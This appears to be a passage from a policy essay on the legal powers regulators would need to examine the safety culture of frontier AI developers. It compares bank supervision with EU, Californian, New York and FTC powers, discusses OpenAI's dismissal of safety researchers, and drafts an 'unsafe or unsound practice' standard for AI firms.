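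Neither section lets a supervisor compel an employee to sit down and answer questions. The Act keeps that power for formal investigations, which the regulators can open only if they have good reason. In routine supervision they rely on rules that require firms, and most of their staff, to be open and cooperative. A banker who refused to talk could face disciplinary action and might struggle to win approval for a senior job. British supervisors can therefore interview people every week without a specific power to do so, because they can discipline both the bank and the banker. An AI supervisor without that kind of hold over individuals would need an explicit interview power. (Dutch law has a simple version, a general duty to cooperate with a supervisor's reasonable demands.)

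None of these American or British provisions expressly covers attending board meetings. Banks let examiners attend because they must open all their affairs to them, or must cooperate with them, and so have little to gain from refusing.

### What the AI laws provide

The European Union has the strongest information powers over frontier developers. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires and any other information needed to assess compliance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office, the Commission department responsible for the most capable models, evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate serious risks across the EU, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*,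 so it doesn't have to suspect a breach.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lets European Commission officials who are evaluating a model demand its source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would track the officials' activity. When they appoint outside experts, they must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Accenture would struggle to meet this criterion because it is Anthropic's business partner.

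All this access is to the model. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 of the EU AI Act, as enacted in 2024, mentions interviewing a developer's staff. By contrast, the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, lets the Commission interview anyone who consents, inspect premises and require explanations during inspections. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand a frontier model's weights, which culture examiners would hardly use, but these two articles do not expressly give it the right to ask a researcher why she withdrew a memo.

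The Commission first used Article 91 in late August, when it sent formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

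Providers of general-purpose AI models probably have to answer the AI Office's requests for information, because the EU AI Act as enacted allows fines for failing to answer. Mondaq also calls such requests legally binding. The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and under the Act's separate rules for certain AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request. That title probably doesn't make a reply optional for general-purpose models.

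Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further information on how many safety incidents they had had, how these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The last question comes close to asking about culture, but the companies can have lawyers draft the answer. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three advocacy groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and urge the EU to build the capacity to check them.

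Officials could get further by asking about the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that most leading American developers have signed as a way of complying with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff published by METR, summarises the Code's measures on risk culture. Signatories must allow people to challenge decisions about risk, keep channels open for raising concerns, and give risk staff enough independence and the right incentives. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy culture is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. The Commission could reasonably ask for the results of those surveys under Article 91, although the company would have chosen the questions.

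American states require much less. California's SB 53 makes developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The largest developers must also send the state a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. The company writes the summary, so the state would learn of the withdrawn memo only if the company chose to include it. SB 53 gives no one the right to examine a developer routinely, but the attorney general, who enforces it, can subpoena documents and witnesses when investigating a suspected breach.

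New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's law, at 72 hours, and requires more detailed safety frameworks, but Kodama and Chen consider the two laws otherwise quite similar. The act also creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers chartered or licensed by the state. The department's bank examiners can already question bankers under oath, but their powers come from New York's banking law and don't extend to AI developers just because the new office is in the same department. The arrangement does give New York staff who know how to run an examination. California's emergency services office, which receives developers' incident reports, has no reason to employ such staff.

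The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct, has broader powers than either state office. It can order companies to answer written questions under oath even when it does not suspect a breach. When it investigates possible deception, it can also demand documents and oral testimony. A developer that advertised its safety framework and then ignored it might be deceiving its customers, so an FTC lawyer could well ask the researcher about the memo. But she would be testifying with a lawyer beside her and every word recorded, so she would have good reason to answer only what she was asked.

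| Law | Board papers and internal messages | Staff surveys | Private interviews | Attendance at meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank law | Yes | Existing results | Yes, under oath if necessary | Not mentioned, but banks usually agree |
| UK bank law | Yes, except privileged material | Existing results | Compulsory in formal investigations; otherwise a duty to cooperate | Through the duty to cooperate |
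| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | If needed to assess compliance | Existing results, on the same condition | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| California SB 53 | Incident reports and some risk summaries | No | Only if the attorney general investigates | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports and filings | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| FTC powers | Yes, by order or subpoena | Existing results | Sworn testimony in an investigation | No |

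### The OpenAI dismissals

Even with a right to interview staff, examiners would learn little if those staff were afraid to answer. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers at the start of October is the best evidence so far on how free a developer's staff feel to talk to outsiders, although the company and the researchers disagree about why it happened.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* has the fullest account. On 1 September a news site published claims about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and the company began looking for the source. It suspected Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang of leaking secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that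 some of them had used disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called them into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information. In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company refers to misconduct beyond what the researchers have described and denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

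The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had blamed the way he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

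Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers have an interest in presenting their dismissal as retaliation. The evidence about their colleagues is second-hand. Korbak told the Journal that people still at OpenAI were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Balesni, quoted by CNBC (2026), wrote that former colleagues worried about the company searching their phones for messages to outsiders. A culture examiner could survey OpenAI's staff independently, which nobody appears to have done.

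Staff seem likely to show some caution whichever account is true. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi) argues that the dismissals would chill speech whatever the reason for them. An employee who believes OpenAI's account still doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong, so the safest course is to avoid evaluators altogether. The researchers asked the company for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. The approved list in OpenAI's November terms for Apollo sets a clear rule, but it excludes most employees.

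A legal power to interview employees would remove part of this fear. Korbak spoke to METR with his employer's permission, and the dispute is partly about how far that permission went. If the law entitled an examiner to question him, OpenAI could not call the conversation unauthorised. But OpenAI might still find his messages to the examiner while looking for the source of a leak. Examiners would need their own secure channel, and the law would have to forbid the company from searching for employees' contacts with them or asking what an employee had said.

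### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws already protect some of these conversations. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish employees responsible for assessing or managing risk for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also have an internal process for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it. California law also protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law.

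METR is not on SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures, so the law's whistleblower protections would not cover an employee who raised a concern with an embedded METR evaluator, even if the company had invited the evaluator in.

Another difficulty is that much of what culture examiners want to hear concerns neither a breach of the law nor a catastrophe. The researcher might tell them that her manager sighs whenever she raises a problem, but she could hardly claim a specific and substantial danger, because her test result was ambiguous and the company followed its framework. Federal law gives American bank employees somewhat broader protection. It covers them if they tell a bank regulator about a possible breach of the law, gross mismanagement or an abuse of authority, but it would not clearly cover a report like hers.

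In Europe, signatories of the Code promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about serious risks. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblowing directive has also given enforceable protection to employees whose contracts fall under EU law. The Commission receives their reports through an online tool. Most employees of the American developers have American contracts, so the Code's promise matters more to them than the directive.

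Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman in October, asking him to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. He was free to refuse. An examination law could protect any truthful answer to an examiner, whether or not it disclosed a breach. Employees would then not have to decide, before speaking, whether their concern was serious enough to qualify for protection.

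### Limits on the power

American developers could challenge an access power under the Fourth Amendment, which also protects businesses from unreasonable searches. They would have little chance of blocking ordinary demands for documents. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts have generally enforced such demands if they are within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to its inquiry.

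Surprise inspections are harder to defend. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because owners had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but said it had recognised only four: liquor, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. AI developers have no comparable history of inspection. A legislature could avoid the problem by giving developers a few days to object before a judge, provided they preserved the material in the meantime. This delay would be acceptable for examiners tracing a decision made months earlier.

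In the United States, the right against self-incrimination lets employees decline to answer an examiner's question if the answer might help convict them of a crime, but companies do not have this right. In Britain, prosecutors generally can't use compelled answers against the person who gave them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021, in a case about insider dealing, that people may stay silent when their answers could expose them to penalties of a criminal kind. Few answers about how a team handles dissent would incriminate anyone. Legislators could go further and bar the use of an interview against the person who gave it, unless that person lied. This would hardly hinder culture examiners, because their findings describe groups.

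Developers could also use legal privilege to resist examiners, though it would obstruct interviews less than requests for documents. A company could have its lawyers direct every potentially embarrassing safety review and then refuse to release the reports. But in the United States the privilege covers what employees tell the lawyers, not the underlying facts, so examiners could still ask a researcher what her test found and how her manager reacted.

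Companies will probably object most strongly to sharing trade secrets. Anthropic excludes model architectures, the basic designs of its models, from what it asks employees to share with METR, because a leak would be so damaging. Culture examiners might accept a similar exclusion most of the time. But it would fail in a case like OpenAI's, where the dismissed researchers say they had objected to new designs that could make models harder to monitor. An examiner looking into how managers handled that objection would need to learn something about the designs.

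A supervisor also has to protect its sources when a company exercises its right to defend itself. When the Commission seeks to fine a developer, the Commission's implementing regulation generally lets a few of the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts see every document on the file without redactions, except the Commission's internal papers. They may not share the documents with their client, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. A researcher who sent the Commission her memo would still risk having her employer's outside lawyers read it. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) asks for stronger protection for people who supply information under a similar draft regulation for AI systems. Culture examiners could reduce the risk by keeping interviews separate from any proceedings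 that could lead to a fine.

Staff abroad are harder to question. An American agency generally could not force a British researcher at Google DeepMind's London headquarters to testify, but it could require the parent company to make her available and penalise the company if it did not. Bank supervisors have long dealt with this through agreements with their foreign counterparts, and British regulators can appoint an investigator to question someone at a foreign regulator's request. Neither method would help much with a Chinese developer if the Chinese government objected.

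### A minimum statute

A short law could give culture examiners the powers they need. It would let them require any record a developer controls, and a private interview with any employee or contractor, without alleging a breach. The company would have to comply wherever the record or person was. Examiners could also survey staff directly and attend any meeting, including the board's, where people discuss the safety or release of a frontier model. A developer that refused would face a penalty large enough to deter refusal.

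The company could not choose who was interviewed, send its own lawyer or ask about the interview afterwards. Employees could bring their own lawyer. No confidentiality agreement would apply to what they told an examiner, and the company could not punish them for any honest answer. A model for this is the American securities rule that forbids companies to impede people from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission about possible violations, including by enforcing confidentiality agreements.

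American legislators would also need to copy § 1828(x), so that developers could share privileged documents with supervisors without losing the privilege against people suing them, and provide the quick hearing before a judge. They could leave out the power to demand weights and source code, which is needed to examine models but is mostly unnecessary for examining culture.

The EU and New York could create the necessary powers by amending existing law. European legislators could add the interview and inspection powers they wrote for online platforms to the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models, preferably without the requirement that interviewees consent. New York could extend its bank examiners' powers to the new office's work on AI developers. California would need to do more, since no state body there has the job of examining developers.

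If legislators will not grant all of these powers, they should give priority to the power to interview staff privately. The Commission can already ask for documents, and a subpoena can produce messages once somebody suspects a breach. But a researcher who has stopped objecting may leave nothing in writing, and an official who has never spoken to her has no reason to ask for her messages.

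## "Unsafe or unsound practice" as a legal standard for AI developers

Examiners with these powers could interview the researcher, read her manager's reply and conclude that people on her team stop objecting once a release date is near. They might also conclude that nobody broke a rule. Unless the law attaches some consequence to such a finding, the company can ignore it.

Legislators could not fix a developer's culture by writing a rule against each bad habit. For example, a rule that managers must answer every objection would not help if a researcher has stopped raising them. Bank supervisors rely instead on broad standards, such as the American ban on unsafe or unsound practices. Regulators, banks and judges have argued about that phrase for sixty years, and their disputes offer some guide to how a similar standard for AI developers might fare.

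### Horne's definition

Until 1966, American regulators had few options between advising a bank and taking a drastic step such as closing it or ending its deposit insurance. Tarullo notes that such steps were often too severe to use. Congress then gave regulators the power, under 12 U.S.C. § 1818(b), to order a bank to stop an unsafe or unsound practice that is under way or that they have reasonable cause to expect. The bank can contest the charge at a hearing and appeal to a federal court. An unsafe or unsound practice can also be grounds for fines and the loss of deposit insurance, but Congress did not define the term.

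Courts have often used a definition of "unsafe or unsound practice" from a memorandum by John Horne, who chaired the agency that supervised savings and loan associations (mortgage lenders funded by savers' deposits). Members of Congress read the memorandum into the record of both houses in 1966. Under his definition, what an institution does or neglects to do is unsafe or unsound if it breaches "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" and could, if it went on, expose the institution, its shareholders or the deposit insurance funds to "abnormal risk or loss or damage".

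The definition requires both imprudent conduct and abnormal risk. It therefore excludes a careful bank that loses money on an unlucky loan, and it may exclude a bank whose only fault is keeping sloppy minutes. Culture examiners would usually find imprudence easier to prove than abnormal risk. They can show that Havenbank's directors approved a large purchase in twenty minutes, but they would have to argue that approving purchases this quickly exposes the bank to unusual losses.

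### From Groos to Gulf Federal

In *Groos National Bank v. Comptroller of the Currency* (1978), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Congress meant to leave the "progressive definition and eradication" of unsafe practices to regulators' expertise. On that view, the standard could change as banking changed, and a regulator who objected to a domineering chief executive would start with an advantage in court.

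Three years later, in *Gulf Federal v. Federal Home Loan Bank Board* (1981), the same court was much stricter with the regulator. A savings and loan association had charged borrowers slightly more interest than their contracts allowed. The regulator argued that borrowers might sue and that the public might lose confidence in the association. The court thought the risk from lawsuits was too remote, and warned that the argument about confidence "would result in open-ended supervision". It required a reasonably direct effect on the association's financial soundness, so the borrowers' own losses were not enough.

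Later courts often kept this link to the institution's finances. In *Johnson v. Office of Thrift Supervision* (1996), the court described practices that "threaten the financial integrity" of an institution, and in *Michael v. FDIC* (2012), another court referred to abnormal risk to an institution's financial stability. The part about prudence has also limited regulators. In *MCorp Financial v. Board of Governors* (1990), the Federal Reserve wanted a holding company to put money into its failing banks. The Fifth Circuit said that a prudent company would not waste its assets that way, although the Supreme Court later reversed the ruling on jurisdictional grounds.

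Under these cases, supervisors can still make findings about a bank's culture, because a board that ignores bad news may well lose the bank's money. Such findings would be much harder to support at an AI developer, where the people at risk may be outside the company.

### The definition of 2026

On 7 October 2025, two federal regulators, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), proposed to define "unsafe or unsound practice" by regulation for the first time (Sheppard Mullin, *OCC And FDIC Propose Rules To Eliminate Reputation Risk And Debanking*, 2025). The OCC supervises national banks, and the FDIC insures deposits and supervises many state banks. They adopted the definition on 27 August 2026, and it took effect on 2 November (Orrick, *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention*, 2026).

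The final rule, OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), keeps Horne's first part almost word for word but narrows the second. The practice must either have already materially harmed the bank's financial condition or be "likely", if it continues, to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Horne had required only that the harm be possible. Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* points out that the new definition of financial harm covers capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, but not management, the sixth area on which American regulators rate banks.

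Some commenters told the regulators that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The regulators replied that this did not match their experience, but they did not publish evidence for their view in the rule. DNB's programme rests on something close to the opposite view, and research summarised by Columbia SIPA also supports it.

Examiners can still send a bank a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice that it must fix a problem, under a somewhat lower standard. They need only show that an imprudent practice could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm under foreseeable conditions. The regulators believe this standard would have let examiners act against Silicon Valley Bank, because the rise in interest rates was foreseeable in 2022.

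At Havenbank, examiners who knew about the rival's bad loans could probably send such a notice about the purchase, but they would struggle to send one about the board's habits. Those would more likely be the subject of a "supervisory observation", which the bank need not act on or even show to its directors. Examiners cannot turn an observation into a formal notice merely because the bank keeps ignoring it, although they can use the underlying facts when they set the bank's rating. An observation is a poor way to deliver a culture finding because DNB's method depends on confronting the board with its own behaviour.

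The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). Bowman had already said in June 2025 that Fed examiners should pay less attention to processes and documentation. Tarullo calls the narrow focus on material financial risks "badly misguided" and expects its effects to stay hidden until a market shock causes unexpectedly large losses.

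### A draft for AI developers

A statute for AI developers could keep Horne's structure and change what each part refers to:

> An unsafe or unsound practice is an act, failure to act or habit of decision-making, in developing, securing, using or releasing a frontier model, that (1) falls short of the care a prudent developer would take, given what this developer knew or should have known; and (2) if continued, could reasonably be expected to materially increase the risk of catastrophic harm to people outside the company.

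The biggest change needed is to count harm to people outside the company. Under the bank definition, a developer whose model helped someone spread a disease would have acted unsafely only if the disaster also threatened the company's finances. A rich developer could survive losses that would ruin a small one, so the richest would have the most freedom to be careless. Ball's proposed protection from lawsuits would make this worse, because the company would bear even less of the loss. One commenter on the bank rule similarly complained that a large bank can cause trouble across the financial system without suffering much itself. The OCC and FDIC answered that risk to the system is a separate matter from a bank's safety and soundness.

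Legislators could borrow the definition of catastrophic harm from California's SB 53. That law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. A fixed threshold would stop supervisors from using the standard against minor faults such as a chatbot's rudeness. It would also exclude serious harms that spread slowly across many incidents, and legislators would need a separate provision to cover those.

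The draft omits "generally accepted" because a handful of developers could otherwise set the standard by their own behaviour. If all of them skipped a test, skipping it would be accepted practice. An American court addressed the same problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Bank regulators similarly reserve the right to decide that a widespread practice is imprudent. They also say that prudence does not require banks to copy the best practices examiners have seen at other banks, and an AI supervisor could usefully adopt the same limit.

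This leaves open what a prudent developer would do, and experts often disagree about that. They agree more on how a developer should handle an objection than on whether the objection is right. A supervisor could start from the commitments on challenge in the EU's Code of Practice without first settling which safety tests work.

The likelihood of harm is the hardest element to draft. If the law required a catastrophe to be likely, supervisors could rarely act, since even a reckless release would usually not cause one. Some commenters made the same objection to the bank rule, arguing that regulators could no longer address improbable but very costly dangers. The draft therefore takes the lower standard used for bank notices and applies it to an increase in risk.

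Another of Learned Hand's opinions, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), suggests one way to weigh severity against probability. In his formula, a person should take a precaution when its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. A one in 10,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster gives an expected loss of $1 million, so a developer should run a $200,000 test that would prevent it, even though the disaster is unlikely. But nobody can reliably estimate the probability of most risks from AI, and the bank regulators refused to make examiners quantify even ordinary financial harm, because the numbers would give a false sense of precision. An AI supervisor would have to describe a plausible route from the practice to the harm and explain why the practice makes the harm more probable.

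### One release

Suppose a tester at an AI developer objects that nobody has measured how well a new model can carry out cyberattacks with the software tools customers will get. The release lead replies "noted", and the team releases the model two days later. The company's safety framework requires a cyberattack test, which the team ran without those tools, but it has no rule about answering objections. Six months after the release, nobody has used the model in a serious attack.

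Under the 2026 bank definition, examiners could at most make an observation, because financial harm to the company was never likely. Horne's wording would give them a slightly stronger case, since a victim might have sued the developer. But the judges in *Gulf Federal* would probably have called the loss from such a suit too remote.

The draft would let examiners go further, but not on the missing written reason alone. They would ask the release lead what he knew on Wednesday. If he could explain that the company had tested a nearly identical model with the same tools and found no difference, he kept a poor record but took reasonable care. If he had no answer, he released the model without knowing whether the tester was right.

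A developer could not defend a practice by showing that nothing had gone wrong, because the draft's test is what would happen if the practice continued. Banking law likewise lets regulators act before losses occur, while they can still prevent them. In *Frontier State Bank v. FDIC* (2012), an appeals court upheld an order against a bank whose strategy left it exposed to a rise in interest rates.

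Examiners would then look at how the team had handled other objections. Suppose it ignores eight a year, and each has a one in twenty chance of identifying a serious danger. If the objections are independent, the chance that the team ignores at least one correct warning is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, in the first year and about 71% over three years. The one in twenty is invented, and real examiners would have no such figure, but the calculation shows why a habit of ignoring objections can be unsafe even when each release was probably safe. If the team had answered every other objection properly, a single lapse would deserve a conversation rather than a formal finding.

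The case of the researcher who withdrew her memo is harder because nobody overrode her. Examiners would need evidence that managers had discouraged objections, such as similar replies to her colleagues or a survey showing that they also kept quiet. Even then, the company could argue that she had changed her mind.

### Vagueness and fair notice

A developer facing an order under this standard could argue that no company can know in advance what "prudent" means. American courts hold that the government must give people fair notice of what the law requires before punishing them. Judges tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law, but a developer could still challenge a multi-million-dollar fine for failing to meet a level of care that the standard never specified.

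Supervisors could reduce this problem by using the standard mainly for notices and orders about future conduct. An order under § 1818(b) specifies what a bank must stop doing, so the bank has clear notice before it risks a penalty for disobeying. An AI supervisor could reserve fines for breaches of an order or a specific rule, and publish anonymised examples of conduct it considered unsafe. These measures would not remove the objection entirely, because a developer that had to postpone a release would lose money even if it never paid a fine.

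In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court also ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so judges must now find the best reading themselves. This makes *Groos*, which deferred to regulators' expertise, a less secure precedent. But the Court recognised that Congress may give an agency discretion, for instance by using a word such as "reasonable". Judges then check that the agency has stayed within its limits and explained its decision. Congress could protect an AI standard by saying expressly that the supervisor may define prudent development through rules and individual cases.

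Tarullo thinks courts might eventually make bank regulators use formal rule-making for some traditional forms of guidance. He does not expect this soon, because the regulators have given banks essentially everything they asked for, which leaves banks little reason to sue. AI developers would have more reason to sue a supervisor that took its job seriously.

Wills's point that rigid rules for AI would soon go out of date is also the best argument for an open standard. A commenter on the bank rule recalled that before the 2008 crisis, regulations could not keep up with changes in banks' products. AI products change faster. Even regulators who wanted to restrict examiners' discretion could not eliminate it from the rule. They declined to list the generally accepted standards or define "likely" and "material" numerically. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision*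 observes that the rule's practical effect will depend on how examiners apply those terms.

The same episode shows the danger of leaving too much undefined. Because Congress never said whose losses count or how probable they must be, two agencies under political control could narrow the standard without its approval, and a later administration could widen it again just as easily. An AI statute should therefore settle the second part of the definition, on harm and likelihood, and specify that harm to outsiders counts. It should leave the supervisor to develop the first part, on prudence, because the meaning of prudence has to change as the technology does.

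### A duty to follow one's own framework

Legislators could avoid most of these problems by requiring each developer only to keep its published promises. California's SB 53 already does this. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that wrote its own rules would struggle to argue that it lacked notice of them. A court would only need to compare what the company did with what it promised, without choosing between rival experts.

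But such a duty gives developers a reason to promise little. A commitment to "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break, whereas a company that commits to twenty specific tests breaks its word if it misses any of them. In the invented case, the release team broke no promise, because it ran the required test and the framework had no rule on objections. Withdrawing the memo would not be a breach either.

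A law could fill some of these gaps by prescribing part of the framework. SB 53 already requires the framework to cover the internal governance that makes sure people follow it. Legislators could add a rule that nobody may override a safety objection without recording who decided and why. The release lead's one-word reply would then be a violation that an auditor could find quickly.

A specific rule would be the better standard for ordinary cases. Supervisors would probably enforce it in more of them than an open-ended standard, because they would need less courage and less evidence to do so. The broader standard would still be necessary for developers that satisfied the rule without changing their habits. For example, if the rule required a written reason in response to each objection, a release lead could comply by pasting "benefits outweigh risks" under every one.

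## Judging safety culture when experts disagree about safe practice

An examiner who finds "benefits outweigh risks" pasted under every objection can tell that the release lead gave the objections little thought, but not whether any of them was right. At a bank, she could often find out by using accepted measures of risk and the industry's long record of failures, which an AI supervisor would lack.

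### What experts disagree about

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) contrasted AI with older industries such as medicine, where companies generally have to show a drug's effect on predefined measures of health. Anyone estimating whether a future AI model could help make a biological weapon had no such model to study and no past cases to count. Developers have since had accidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, but too few to show how often a serious one will happen.

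Tests of the models have not settled how risky they are. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models arrive before such studies finish.

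Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, wrote the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he personally did not think the AI systems of the time posed a high risk of catastrophe. He was much less sure about future systems that might seek power against their developers' wishes, and he thought people might end up with only "an educated guess" about the danger.

Official lists of dangers also differ. The EU's Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation, which is missing from the list that Kodama and Chen give for California's SB 53. Anthropic's February policy stopped mentioning nuclear weapons and cyber operations, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, who guess that the company no longer expected them to lead to catastrophe. (Anthropic deals with risks that only the law requires it to cover in separate documents.)

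Experts disagree about safeguards too, sometimes within one company. Karnofsky recalls that some Anthropic staff thought its security standard should stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing a model, while others thought it had a lower aim. He also worries that the effort to protect models from theft drew attention away from more ordinary security work.

Experts even disagree about whether pausing is safer. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might be worse off. Williams and Freund, who research AI governance, accept much of this argument but still think that dropping the pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In banking, by contrast, hardly anybody thinks that holding more capital makes a bank more likely to fail.

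### Judging the process without judging the risk

A supervisor could respond by separating the question of whether a practice is safe, such as releasing a model after a certain test, from the question of whether the company handles doubt, dissent and error well. Culture examiners would judge only the second, using process markers, which are signs in a company's records and conduct that people can raise problems and get a proper answer.

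Some markers are easy to check. Examiners can count how many recorded objections received a reasoned answer before the decision, and how often an objection changed anything. They can also compare a company's promises with what it did. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. An examiner does not need an opinion about biological weapons to ask who noticed these lapses and whether the company fixed them. Anthropic responded to the delay by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, so that staff would not have to rush. The examiner could ask the testers whether they had wanted this change.

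The best evidence that the two judgements can be separated comes from Karnofsky's account of the old policy. It would have required very costly safeguards or a pause if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher danger thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. A culture examiner could record that pressure as a risk regardless of what the models could do, because assessors who know which answer their employer needs are less likely to reach a different one.

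Handling dissent well is also more valuable when experts disagree. If nobody knows which specialists are right, a company that listens to only one side will be slow to discover if that side is wrong.

A company can deliberate carefully and still do something reckless. For years before the Challenger disaster, NASA's engineers and managers reviewed damage to the seals on the space shuttle's booster rockets in formal meetings, and repeatedly accepted it. In January 1986 a seal failed, and seven astronauts died. An examiner who counted how many warnings were answered might have given the programme good marks until the night before the launch, when managers at a contractor overruled engineers who objected to launching in the cold. An AI developer could also answer every objection thoughtfully and then take a risk that most outsiders would refuse.

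Markers based on records would also miss the researcher who withdrew her memo, so examiners would still need private interviews.

Examiners would also bring their own views of risk. Because they can't pursue every objection, an examiner who considers biological weapons a distraction will pick different cases from one who worries a great deal about them. Examiners may also draw opposite lessons from the same fact. Karnofsky blames the pressure on assessors largely on the pledge, whose consequences he considers unreasonable, but an examiner might want to keep the pledge and move the assessors out of the company's control.

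The separation therefore works better for establishing facts than for grading them. To mark a finding red rather than orange, as DNB does, an examiner has to judge how much an ignored warning matters. She could base the grade on how bad the outcome would be if the warning were right, since specialists who disagree about whether a model could help cause an epidemic still agree that an epidemic would be terrible. But this would not identify a company that deliberates well and takes a serious risk anyway. Someone with technical expertise and the power to delay a release would have to judge the risk itself.

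### A yardstick the company can change

A developer's own safety framework is the most convenient standard, because examiners can judge the company against risks and safeguards it chose itself. But the company can change that standard, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its framework.

Anthropic's old scaling policy tied levels of capability to levels of safeguards. The company described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, but a footnote allowed it to relax those safeguards if competitors were not taking similar precautions. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Those recommendations now include strong protection against theft by foreign governments. Anthropic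 also publishes a list of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will wait until it contains the risk as well as they do. Otherwise it may go ahead if it explains its reasons. An examiner who checked only for compliance might therefore have judged the same release a breach in January and acceptable in March.

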